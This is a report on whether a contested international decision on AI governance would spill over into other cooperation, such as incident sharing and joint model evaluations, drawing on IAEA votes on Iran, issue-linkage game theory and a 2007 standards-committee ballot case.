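# Whether a divisive international decision on AI governance harms other AI safety cooperation

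## What it means for a divided decision to harm other cooperation

Governments cooperate on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in several places. At the United Nations, they vote on resolutions and debate whether AI needs binding international rules. With much less publicity, officials also warn one another about AI systems that have failed or been misused, and government institutes develop common ways to test what new models can do. This less public work depends on many of the same states that argue at the United Nations, and little besides goodwill keeps them cooperating.

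Suppose a large majority of states adopts a limit on the most advanced AI models, and the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, votes against it. The decision would harm other cooperation if, for example, the outvoted government then stopped reporting AI incidents to the others or withdrew its experts from joint testing. The majority would have a rule that lacks the support of one of the states it most needed, and would no longer receive information it used to get.

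Governments may soon face this choice. In September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a statement, backed by 22 political leaders, asking UN members to explore a new institution for AI. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. The statement is not binding, but states had already split over AI in a UN vote that February, and a formal proposal for an institution could well split them again. The signatories also want common AI standards and systems for sharing reports of serious incidents, so the statement combines its most contentious proposal with cooperation that the proposal could endanger.

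A *divisive decision* is an international decision that states take or block despite the declared opposition of states whose cooperation matters. Blocking counts because a minority's veto can leave as much bitterness as a majority's vote. *Spillover* is a fall in cooperation on a separate matter that would not have happened without the decision. *Insulation* is any rule, habit or arrangement that keeps a dispute on one matter from affecting another.

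*Coupling or decoupling?* (van der Putten, van der Meer and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Dutch foreign and defence ministries, defines negative spillover more loosely, as cooperation or tension in one area undermining what states pursue in another. Both definitions require the harm to fall on a separate matter, and the stricter one also requires that the harm would not have occurred without a divisive decision. Each condition rules out a case that at first looks relevant.

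In June 2022 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, rebuked Iran by 30 votes to 2 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared uranium. *IAEA Board Rebukes Iran* (Davenport, 2022) reports that Iran responded by disconnecting 27 of the agency's cameras. The rebuke and the response both concerned what the agency may see of Iran's nuclear programme, so this was a dispute on one matter. The case is borderline, however, because according to Davenport the loss of the cameras had no effect on the investigation itself.

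The Arctic Council, a forum of eight northern states, fails the other condition. Seven of them stopped attending its meetings in March 2022 because Russia, the eighth member and then the chair, had invaded Ukraine, as they explained in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement on Arctic Council cooperation following Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2022). The war, rather than any decision of the Council, reduced cooperation.

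The Iranian case is relevant to how states might design an AI institution. If the new UN body itself collected incident reports, a government that rejected the body and sent it no reports would be in Iran's position, because the dispute would concern a single matter. There would be spillover if the reports went through a separate channel and stopped after the vote.

### Five routes from a decision to the damage

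The most familiar route is *retaliation*, in which a state withholds cooperation elsewhere as punishment. Russia refused to work with NATO on nuclear arms control after NATO condemned its conduct in Crimea, according to van der Putten and colleagues. A recorded vote makes retaliation easier to target because the losing side can see how each state voted. Retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, since a government that stops sharing warnings about AI failures can expect to receive fewer of them. Game theorists study this trade-off with models of repeated games.

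*Bargaining* can look just like retaliation from outside, but a bargaining state withholds cooperation to win a concession. An outvoted state might, for example, refuse to approve next year's joint testing programme until the majority exempts that state's military systems from the new rule. The state has to make its terms known so that others can meet them, and it has a reason to restore cooperation once they do.

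*Exit* covers leaving a body, ceasing to fund it, and being shut out of it. A government that quits an organisation over one vote also quits the committees there whose work it never objected to. Non-payment can have a similar but milder effect. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that when the IAEA board voted on Iran again in June 2026, one of its 35 members did not take part because it was in arrears. Nothing suggests that a dispute caused those arrears, but the effect would be the same if one had. Van der Putten and colleagues list a subtler variant, forum-shopping, in which states turn to whichever body is most likely to favour their preferences.

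A divided decision can damage other cooperation through *procedure*, without any ill will. A meeting may fall short of its quorum, the number of members who must attend before it can act, or a dispute may take up the time on the agenda. A working group on test methods could lose its yearly session because the delegations spent the week on the wording of a treaty. In bodies that work under a consensus rule, by which a decision passes only if no member objects, members may also lose the habit of letting routine items through, and any one of them can then hold up any item. The Arctic pause shows how far such a stoppage can reach, whatever its cause. The seven states also stayed away from the Council's subsidiary bodies, and they did not announce a limited resumption until June 2022 (Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation*,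 2022).

The last route is *loss of trust* among the officials who do the work. During the talks on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, diplomats from Austria, Ireland and Mexico campaigned so hard that colleagues from other countries resented it, and American lobbying against the talks embittered the treaty's supporters. Van der Putten and colleagues thought such feelings might plausibly carry over into other work, but their interviewees generally said this had not happened.

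The interviewees gave ordinary reasons for this insulation. Arms-control diplomats are specialists who have little contact with colleagues in other fields, and a Russian official who deals with borders may hardly know what Austria said about nuclear weapons. Officials who do know also realize that they may need Austria's help on something else next month. However, the interviewees saw little harm spread from disputes in technical fields of medium priority, and a great deal from disputes over territory, which governments treat as central to their security.

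It is not clear which side of that line AI falls on. Test methods and incident forms are among the most technical subjects in diplomacy, which would help insulate cooperation on them from a dispute. But heads of government would follow a vote on a binding limit on frontier models, and the objecting state would probably see the limit as a question of national power. Cooperation would also be less insulated wherever one small AI unit in a ministry, rather than separate staff, handled both the treaty talks and the incident reports.

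### Incident sharing and evaluation standards

*Incident sharing* means telling other governments or developers about AI failures, misuse or loss of control. A report shared between governments typically goes from the company that runs the model to its own government, and then abroad. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes such systems along seven dimensions, including who reports to whom, whether near misses count as well as actual harm, whether anyone enforces the duty to report, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, has drawn up a common framework of 29 criteria to make reports from different countries comparable, and each country may adapt it to its own law.

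Some jurisdictions require AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. California requires developers to report critical incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours. Both examples come from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, notes that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. In China, several agencies divide oversight among them. A government that sends few reports abroad may therefore have few to send, so a low number of reports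 is not necessarily a sign of spillover from a divided decision.

Warnings from one government to another depend on promises. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. That November, a French-led declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, committed its signatories to early warning of serious cyber incidents and of failures to control AI systems. Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were among the first governments to sign, along with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the University of Ottawa's Florian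 Martin-Bariteau did not object to the declaration's content but doubted that it would work without regulators to follow it up.

*Evaluation standards* are agreed methods for testing what an AI model can do and how safe it is. Without them, two institutes can test the same model and get different results because they used different settings or scoring criteria. Much of the joint work takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator.

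The network runs joint tests and produces written guidance. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint test of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Britain, Singapore and Japan led institutes from other members in testing for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability during a test, and log and debug the runs.

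China does not belong to the network, so it could not leave in protest at a UN decision it opposed. A decision that the United States opposed could harm the network far more. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to the Stanford count that Lee and Hedlin cite.

Both activities require continuing work. Test methods age as models change, and the network's members already plan further guidance on agents. Each incident report requires a new decision to share embarrassing information with foreigners. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 also depends on continuing work. According to the government statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), it will involve regular exchanges on evaluation methods, sensitive reporting through intelligence-sharing channels, and possibly staff exchanges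 and coordinated evaluations. A government could let all of these lapse without withdrawing from the partnership, just by answering more slowly and sending less.

The most useful information is also the easiest to withhold. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should be as open with each other as possible, except about details such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. Officials share such details only with people they trust, if at all, so if they lost trust in each other, they could keep meeting as before but exchange much less useful information.

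### How to judge a case

Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the decision, so evidence of spillover is always indirect. A natural first step is to compare cooperation before and after the decision, as measured by meetings attended, money paid, staff sent and reports filed. That comparison alone can easily mislead. Iran is a good example, even though its dispute concerned a single issue.

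On 20 November 2025 the IAEA board passed a further resolution on Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. Iran's foreign minister then declared a September agreement on resuming inspections terminated and blamed the resolution. However, Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had called the agreement void before the vote and, by the agency's account, had taken no steps to carry it out. A state's own explanation is some evidence of its motives, but a government that wants to leave an agreement anyway gains by blaming the vote. Censure also does not always reduce cooperation. After the board rebuked Iran in June 2020, Iran let inspectors take samples at two of the sites under investigation.

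The events of November 2025 stemmed from the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that June. The strikes are an example of a *common cause*, a third factor, such as a war or a change of government, that produces both the dispute and the fall in cooperation. They led Iran to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the board's resolution was in large part an attempt to restore it. The effects of later votes are even harder to assess. The United States launched airstrikes on Iran the same day the board passed its June 2026 resolution, AP reported. By September the agency was asking the UN to hold Iran to account, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). Comparing dates could not separate the effect of the votes from that of the airstrikes.

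The same doubt applies to Russia's refusal to discuss nuclear arms with NATO. The refusal followed NATO's condemnation, so it looks like retaliation, but the condemnation followed the events in Crimea, which might have ended the talks even if NATO had said nothing. Most of the people whom van der Putten and colleagues interviewed said that relations between Russia and the United States had been getting worse before 2014. A common cause can often be identified by checking whether cooperation was already falling before the decision.

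It also helps to look for cooperation that continued. If an outvoted state leaves one project but keeps up all its others, it is worth examining how that project was linked to the decision. If the state pulls back everywhere, even from work with states that voted the same way, a change of government or a general worsening of relations is the more likely explanation. Cooperation that survives can also suggest what protected it. After Russia annexed Crimea, political dialogue between the European Union and Russia froze, but their security services and police stayed in contact about terrorism and crime. Van der Putten and colleagues found that the freeze made this practical work harder, and that Belgium, Germany and France, which have sizeable Chechen communities, had the clearest incentive to continue it.

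Any collection of cases will probably overrepresent ruptures, because a walkout produces an official statement and press coverage, while a committee that meets as usual after a bitter vote produces minutes that hardly anyone reads. There is also a bias in the other direction, because diplomats may never hold a vote they expect to do serious harm, which keeps the most dangerous decisions out of the record.

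Van der Putten and colleagues looked for possible damage and mostly did not find it. They acknowledge that their study was limited because they picked the likely patterns of spillover in advance, relied mainly on 14 interviews, and wrote when the nuclear ban treaty was only a few months old. Many of the interviewees were officials, who have some professional interest in believing that their colleagues keep a dispute in one area from affecting work in another. A researcher studying incident sharing would have even less evidence, because an outsider cannot count the warnings that a government decides not to send.

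## Why states link separate issues, and when a break in one breaks the other

The officials whom van der Putten and colleagues interviewed mostly described disputes that did not spread to other issues. But governments sometimes deliberately make conduct on one issue depend on conduct on another, a practice called *issue linkage*. A dispute over one issue can then stop work on the other, even if no diplomat bears a grudge.

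One reason states link issues is to exchange concessions. Suppose one country would gain a lot from an agreement on trade and lose a little from an agreement on migration, while its neighbour is in the opposite position. Either agreement alone would leave one of them worse off, and governments rarely compensate each other in cash, but both countries would gain from the two agreements together. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi, 2001) describes a package of this kind in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, where governments had to accept most of the agreements as a whole, from agriculture to intellectual property. Such packages cause difficulty when a member wants to leave only part of one. *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) suggests that Britain would have liked to keep free trade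 in goods with the European Union while dropping the free movement of workers, which the treaties did not allow.

The other reason states link issues is enforcement. No court can make a government share an incident report, so a promise to share one lasts only as long as the government benefits from keeping it. Linking a weak promise to a strong one can make both worth keeping, and game theorists have worked out the conditions under which it does.

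### When a linked bargain holds

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two governments choose in each period whether to cooperate or cheat. Each does better in that period by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Let *t* be the one-off gain from cheating, *c* the value of cooperation to each government per period, and *d* the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government puts on the next period compared with the present one.

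Assume that each government responds to cheating by never cooperating again, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. A cheat then gains *t* today and loses *c* in every later period. Valued today, the loss is *dc* + *d*²*c* + *d*³*c* and so on, which adds up to *dc*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation can hold if

*t* ≤ *dc*/(1 − *d*).

If governments link two issues, cheating on either ends cooperation on both. A government that cheats on one might as well cheat on the other, so it weighs the total gain from cheating on both against the total loss from ending cooperation on both.

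In an invented example, issue A is a limit on some military uses of AI, which is tempting to break, and issue B is the exchange of warnings about AI incidents. With *d* = 0.8, the multiplier *d*/(1 − *d*) is 4. For A, *t* = 10 and *c* = 2. For B, *t* = 4 and *c* = 3. Later, a conference extends the military limit over the objection of one of the two governments, whose gain from breaking A rises from 10 to 18.

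| Invented example | Gain from cheating | Loss from breakdown (4 × *c*) | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 8 | fails |
| B alone | 4 | 12 | holds |
| A and B linked | 14 | 20 | holds |
| A and B linked, after the decision | 22 | 20 | fails |
| B alone, after the decision | 4 | 12 | holds |

The military limit (A) falls short by 2 on its own, while the warnings (B) have 8 to spare. Linking them uses some of B's surplus to support A. After the decision, the objecting government does best by breaking both, so the warnings stop although nothing about them has changed. This is spillover in the strict sense, and it would not have happened without the link.

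The linked bargain would have survived if A's temptation had risen only to 16. A grievance therefore does no damage until it passes a threshold, and then cooperation on both issues ends.

Whether the link was a mistake depends on how long it lasted. The linked bargain is worth 5 a period to each government until it breaks and nothing afterwards, while B alone would have been worth 3 a period indefinitely. With *d* = 0.8, and ignoring what the cheating government gains at the end, linking is the better choice only if the bargain lasts at least five periods. This assumes the break comes as a surprise, because governments that saw it coming would have less to lose by cheating early.

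### Why the governments might keep B anyway

After A collapses, the exchange of warnings (B) is still worth 3 a period to each side and would hold by itself. Two sensible governments would presumably drop A and continue B. But if both expect to do that, the threat to stop B over A is not credible, so B's surplus never supported A, and A fails from the start. On this view, linkage neither helps A nor endangers B.

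Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, gives a partial answer. He uses the grim trigger in his model but remarks that little would change if punishments ended after a while, or if countries used a scheme by the game theorist van Damme that neither side would want to renegotiate. In van Damme's scheme, the government that cheated has to cooperate for a time without getting cooperation in return, and then normal relations resume. The injured side benefits from this arrangement, so it has no reason to forgive early. In the example, the government that broke the military limit would keep sending warnings for a while without receiving any.

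A contested vote makes that kind of repair harder because the two sides would probably disagree about who cheated. The outvoted government would blame the vote, the majority would blame the refusal to comply, and each would wait for the other to make amends. A government that cares more about the future has more reason to keep its promises, but also more reason to hold out for slightly better terms when the two sides discuss resuming cooperation, which can prolong the break. Governments do suspend work on subjects unrelated to a dispute, as China did with several sets of talks with the United States in 2022.

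So renegotiation seems likely to turn a permanent loss into a pause. A pause in incident warnings may still do harm, since an incident is as likely in the months after a bitter vote as at any other time.

### What the formal results add

McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that two players in several repeated prisoner's dilemmas with each other at once can sustain cooperation that would be irrational in a single game. They can do so by making their conduct in one game depend on what happened in another. He also showed that this cooperation is "often very brittle". Small changes in the payoffs can alter which bargains hold, and adding or removing an issue can destroy an existing bargain.

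In the invented example, cooperation can fail if an issue is either removed or added. If a new UN body takes over incident warnings, removing B from the bargain, cooperation on A fails again. If the two governments add an issue C with *t* = 12 and *c* = 1, the gains from cheating total 26 and the losses 24, so cooperation fails on all three issues. A treaty conference that asks cooperating states to accept a burdensome new obligation might have the same effect, even if every delegate means well.

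Spagnolo is much more favourable to linkage. His model has two countries and any number of issues, each a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both countries have all the relevant information, and complicated agreements cost nothing extra to negotiate or run. If the countries are alike and the issues do not affect each other, the best arrangement is one grand agreement covering everything, because it pools the spare enforcement power from each issue. Rules that forbid linkage, such as those in world trade law, can then only do harm. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that payoffs never change. Under that assumption, no vote can raise *t*, and an agreement that holds on the day of signing holds for good.

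Spagnolo's exception, which is more useful for AI, concerns issues that are complements, meaning that success on one makes success on the other more valuable. Cheating on both at once is then especially rewarding. A government can reduce that temptation by delegating the issues to separate independent agencies, as many have done with central banks, so that no single office can break every promise at once. Spagnolo finds that linkage may harm cooperation if it rules out such delegation, provided the issues have similar enforcing power and pooling that power would gain little.

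Incident reports and common tests look like complements, since a foreign warning about a model is more useful to an institute that can rerun the relevant test. That is some reason to leave each to a specialist body with its own mandate. Delegation protects the work only if ministers cannot easily take it back. In Spagnolo's model, a law requiring parliament to approve any change in the delegation is enough to stop them. Conconi is more doubtful, because governments are always tempted to regain control and rarely delegate in international economic relations. An AI institute inside a ministry has much less independence than a central bank.

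The break can also begin in domestic politics. In Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997), the players in a domestic game and an international one can link their punishments. This may strengthen cooperation in both games, but a defection in either may then end cooperation in the other. A legislature that funds joint testing only if its government resists a UN limit would create such a link, even if the diplomats had kept the two subjects apart.

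Unlike Spagnolo, Long and colleagues allow for surprises. In their model, two countries sign agreements on two issues, and each then learns privately how well each issue has turned out for it. Either country can leave an agreement, and then both get nothing from it. With separate agreements, a country can leave one and stay in the other, but with a single agreement covering both issues, it has to give up both or neither.

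In an invented example using their formulas, a country has an 80% chance on each issue of a good outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of a bad one. Two separate agreements have an expected value of 12.8 to each country, however bad the bad outcome is, because a country leaves any agreement that turns out badly for it. If the bad outcome is a loss of 5, the linked agreement is worth 13.4, because a country that does badly on one issue stays to keep the benefits of the other. If the loss is 8, the value falls to 12.3. If the loss is 12, one bad outcome outweighs a good one, so a bad outcome on either issue ends cooperation on both, and the value falls to 8.2.

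Long and colleagues also consider outcomes spread evenly over a range. In that case, separate agreements, which they call ringfencing, do better than linked ones once the greatest possible loss exceeds about 2.065 times the average gain. Their model is the closest of these to a divisive decision, because a government that accepted a package can later find one part of it intolerable. Their result suggests keeping incident sharing out of any package that contains a binding limit on frontier models, because the possible loss to an outvoted government is large. It gives much less reason to separate two technical matters. The model leaves out punishment and resentment, so it describes only one of the ways a government might come to leave.

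Stähler and Vaaßen (2025), in *Take one or more at a time?*, extend this line of work to common shocks and find that such shocks make separate agreements relatively more attractive. This is more relevant to a war or a financial crisis than to a vote, because a vote hurts one side and pleases the other.

### Rules that tie issues together or keep them apart

In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi uses a model from Conconi and Perroni (2001) to consider several countries instead of two. She takes trade and cross-border pollution as her example and compares three legal regimes. Under *conditionality*, a country that wants to join one agreement must join the other. Under *separation*, no country may use one agreement to punish conduct under the other. Under *open rules*, countries may do as they like.

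Conditionality tends to work when the pollution rules require little and trade is worth a lot, because a reluctant country then accepts the rules to keep its place in the trade agreement. When the pollution rules are costly, conditionality can backfire and leave the country outside both agreements. It also prevents the other countries from dissolving the pollution agreement while keeping the trade one, which might have stopped the reluctant country from free-riding.

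Keeping the issues separate also has mixed effects. It makes defection more attractive by removing a punishment, but in some cases it discourages defection, because without trade sanctions the remaining countries could not sustain the pollution agreement and the defector would have nothing to free-ride on. Conconi concludes that no rule is best in general. Her model treats agreements as binding once signed, so it covers who joins and cannot show what happens when a member later reneges.

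Applied to AI, her argument implies that states should not make accepting a burdensome limit a condition of taking part in joint testing. If they did, the United States might well stay out of both.

World trade law limits how far governments can use trade to pursue other policies, but it makes an exception for security. In 1988 the United States banned imports of tuna from fleets that did not meet its standards for protecting dolphins, and in 1991 a trade panel ruled against the ban. According to Conconi, the panel reasoned that if one country could use trade to impose its own environmental rules on others, any country could do so for any policy. The security exception lets a government restrict trade when it considers this necessary for its essential security. In 1975 Sweden used it to defend a quota on imported shoes, arguing that it might one day run short of army boots. A rule insulating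 AI testing from political disputes would probably need a similar exception before the major powers would sign it, and governments could invoke it much more plausibly for advanced AI than Sweden could for shoes.

In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) ask when states choose to merge the rules for two subjects. They use "spillover" to mean the effect of one policy on another's goals, whereas this report uses it to mean political fallout. A spillover in their sense is positive when cooperation on one subject helps states achieve their aims on the other, and negative when it gets in the way. Replacing ozone-destroying gases had a negative spillover, for example, because some of the substitutes turned out to warm the climate.

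Many scholars had assumed that both positive and negative spillovers push states to integrate. In Johnson and Urpelainen's model, where states disagree about how much each subject matters, only negative spillovers encourage integration. States merge rules to stop one policy from damaging another, but they can leave the rules separate where the policies already help each other. Johnson and Urpelainen test the theory on the degree of integration among environmental regimes.

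If this theory is right, states have little reason to merge common testing with a limit on frontier models, since better tests would only make the limit easier to apply. The two would stay separate by default, and a fight over the limit would do less damage to testing. Sharing test details that could help someone build a weapon is different, because it would work against the limit's purpose. However, the theory only concerns how states arrange their institutions, and a government angry about the limit could still retaliate by cutting cooperation on testing, even if the two are formally separate.

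### Evidence from negotiations, trade and the laboratory

Researchers have mainly tested whether linkage helps states reach agreement. None of the studies below tracks the same states from a contested vote to their later cooperation on another issue, so each provides only partial evidence on this report's question.

Records of signed treaties cannot show whether linkage helps, because they leave out the talks that failed. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combines new data on failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945 with an existing database of alliance treaties. It uses matching to compare negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar ones that did not. Such offers substantially raised the probability of an agreement. They do not seem to have helped from 1815 to 1859, so the effect may depend on conditions that changed around the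 middle of the nineteenth century.

Poast also thinks his evidence explains why states kept their alliance promises so often, which is slight evidence against the idea that linked bargains break easily. But the governments he studied were adding a benefit to win a partner over. His data include nothing like a divisive decision, which imposes a burden on a partner that has already said no.

Christina Davis found that linking issues helped open agriculture, one of the hardest sectors to open to trade. In negotiations with the United States from 1970 to 1999, Japan and the European Union liberalised farm trade more when an institution had firmly tied it to trade in industrial goods. In her case studies, she traces the effect to domestic politics, because the link gave more interest groups a stake in the outcome. Something similar could protect common AI tests after a divisive vote, since a company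 that sells in ten countries would rather pass one test than ten. Incident sharing has no obvious lobby, as most companies would prefer not to publicise their failures. The trade talks required each side's consent, so they are not evidence of how a government behaves after others have outvoted it.

The most direct evidence on political anger comes from *Business as Usual?*, in which Davis and Meunier (2011) found that negative political events did not reduce American and Japanese trade and investment. They also studied incidents between the United States and France and between Japan and China over roughly the preceding decade, including the effects on conspicuous products such as wine. The worst quarrel between Washington and Paris in those years came close to being a divisive decision, because France had promised in 2003 to veto a Security Council resolution opening the way to war in Iraq.

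This evidence suggests that cooperation on one issue can survive a dispute over another, but that may not hold for AI. Private firms and consumers carry on most trade, and they lose money if they stop. Governments and their institutes exchange incident reports, and a minister can end that exchange with one instruction, without costing anyone a sale. Trade figures could also fail to reflect a loss of trust. Japanese firms' confidence in China has dropped noticeably after periods of political tension, such as the anti-Japanese protests of 2012, even though Japan remains one of China's largest foreign investors.

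Laboratory experiments can rule out a common cause, because the experimenter decides which games each person plays. Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, recruited 212 students at the University of Michigan. Some played one repeated game with one partner. Others played two different games side by side, each with a different partner, for at least 200 rounds. The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, two games in which the players earned most by taking turns, and one in which selfish play was best for everyone.

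In the three games that required coordination or restraint, players reached the efficient outcome in 54.1% of rounds when they played one game and 36.0% when they played two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.034). Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 55.7% to 41.0%, but with so few groups, that drop alone could be due to chance (p = 0.171). Both players were selfish in 46% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when the second game was the one that rewards selfishness, compared with 23% when it was the one with the strongest reward for taking turns, though the evidence for this difference is weaker than for the overall drop in efficient outcomes (p = 0.10).

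The formula for *t* and *c* would not have predicted these failures. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gained 3 tokens by cheating once and lost 3 in every later round if cooperation collapsed. Even near the end, when each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, the expected loss was 27 tokens, nine times the gain. Cooperation often failed even though the condition for it was easily met, because meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

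Retaliation cannot explain the results, because the partner in one game had no part in the other. Bednar and colleagues attribute them to mental strain and to habits that people carry from one game to the next. The closest parallel is a small AI unit that handles a hostile treaty negotiation and an incident exchange in the same week. Its staff may bring wary habits from the negotiation to the exchange, or may have too little attention left for it.

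Other experiments that Bednar and colleagues review have mixed results. Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter found no such influence when people played two identical games with different partners. Cason and Gangadharan found that people cooperated less on a public good while also competing in a market. Unlike state negotiators, the students in these experiments played for small sums and answered to no ministry, and none of them could be outvoted. An experimenter could fairly easily let a majority impose a rule on one player, then observe how that player treats the same people in a second game.

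## Standards bodies after close votes: Office Open XML and ractopamine

Members of an international committee can fail to respond, unlike players in a laboratory game, who must choose in every round. In the autumn of 2007, a joint standards committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) came to a halt because members did not reply to ballots, although nobody was trying to stop its work. Its members are national standards bodies rather than governments. The committee published each member's reply to routine ballots, so the damage is unusually easy to count.

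### How a document format drew in new voters

Microsoft developed Office Open XML as a file format for word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Ecma International, an industry association, made it an Ecma standard and in December 2006 submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology standards. Ecma used the *fast track*, which lets a finished industry standard go to review and a ballot even though no ISO working group drafted it.

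National bodies vote yes, no or abstain, and may attach comments. Abstentions are not counted. A draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members of JTC 1 that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all national bodies that vote are against. If a draft fails, the submitter answers the comments, members discuss them at a meeting, and each national body then has 30 days to change its vote.

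The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and the format failed both tests. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reported 53% in favour among participating members and 74% in favour overall. National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments, which raised just over 1,000 separate issues. The national bodies met in Geneva for a week in February 2008, and by the end of March enough of them had changed their votes for the format to pass. The final vote was 75% in favour among participating members and 14% against overall (ISO, 2008).

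A participating member's vote counts towards both tests, while an observer's counts only towards the second. In the two weeks before the September ballot closed, eleven countries upgraded from observer to participating member. Nine of them voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. Edge found the timing suspicious but said that Microsoft's role was a matter of speculation. There is stronger evidence of its role in Sweden, where Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered companies "marketing assistance" to offset the $2,500 fee for joining the national committee. More than twenty companies joined the committee just before the vote to support the format. The Swedish body annulled the vote because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

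New members also joined SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee for document formats. Its secretariat manager, Ken Holman, welcomed Malta, Venezuela, Pakistan, Poland and Egypt as participating members on 26 August, and Lebanon, New Zealand, South Africa, Romania, Sri Lanka and Chile on 7 September. It is unclear what they stood to gain, since the approval tests depended on membership of JTC 1, and Holman later told the newcomers that their status in SC 34 made no difference to their votes at the Geneva meeting.

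### How unrelated ballots failed

SC 34 had plenty of other work, mostly on technical languages for describing and checking documents. Under its rules, a ballot fails automatically if more than half of the participating members do not reply. An abstention counts as a reply, so a member with no view can still help the committee reach its quorum.

Three ballots in a row failed this way. The first was on whether to set up a formal liaison with the XML Guild, a group of about 20 specialists. Only 8 of the 32 members listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) replied by the deadline, the day after the Office Open XML ballot closed. The other two were on corrections to standards, one for RELAX NG, a language for defining what a valid document may contain, and one for NVDL, which handles documents that mix several such languages.

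| SC 34 ballot | Deadline in 2007 | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison with the XML Guild | 3 September | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | failed |
| RELAX NG correction | 4 October | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | failed |
| NVDL correction | 4 October | 15 of 38 (39.5%) | failed |
| Liaison, asked again | 10 November | 19 of 38 (50.0%) | passed |

No member voted against the corrections to RELAX NG or NVDL. Eight members approved the RELAX NG correction and six abstained, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 872* (2007). The NVDL count, in *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 874* (2007), differs only in that Romania also approved. Both corrections would have passed easily if the committee had counted only the members that replied.

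Quorum failure is a form of the procedural route. The new members had no known objection to RELAX NG and nothing to gain by delaying it. They had apparently joined only to vote on Office Open XML, but they raised the number of replies that every other decision needed. The harm did not depend on which side won. Office Open XML had just lost its first ballot when the RELAX NG corrections failed, and it was still months from approval when the committee began to pass ballots again.

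### Whether the newcomers were to blame

Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer on the Linux Foundation's board who followed the contest on his blog, blamed the new members. In *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007), he reprinted Holman's increasingly desperate memos and argued that the two October ballots would have passed if the new members had not counted towards the quorum. He had heard that about 90% of the committee's earlier ballots had received enough replies.

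A reader objected that two of the three ballots would have failed even with the 30 members the committee had before. Rick Jelliffe, a standards expert who took part in ISO's work and had done a few weeks of paid work for Microsoft, objected that long-standing members were ignoring ballots too, as were countries on both sides of the Office Open XML vote.

Updegrove returned to the figures about ten days later in *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* (2007). Of the eleven countries that had upgraded before the September vote, he listed eight that had not replied to a recent SC 34 ballot. Seven of them had voted for Office Open XML and the eighth had abstained. He assumed that the other three, Ecuador, Jamaica and Uruguay, had replied, but none of the three is on SC 34's list of 38 participating members. He seems to have confused the countries that upgraded in JTC 1 with those that joined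 SC 34, and he left out several countries that Holman had welcomed by name.

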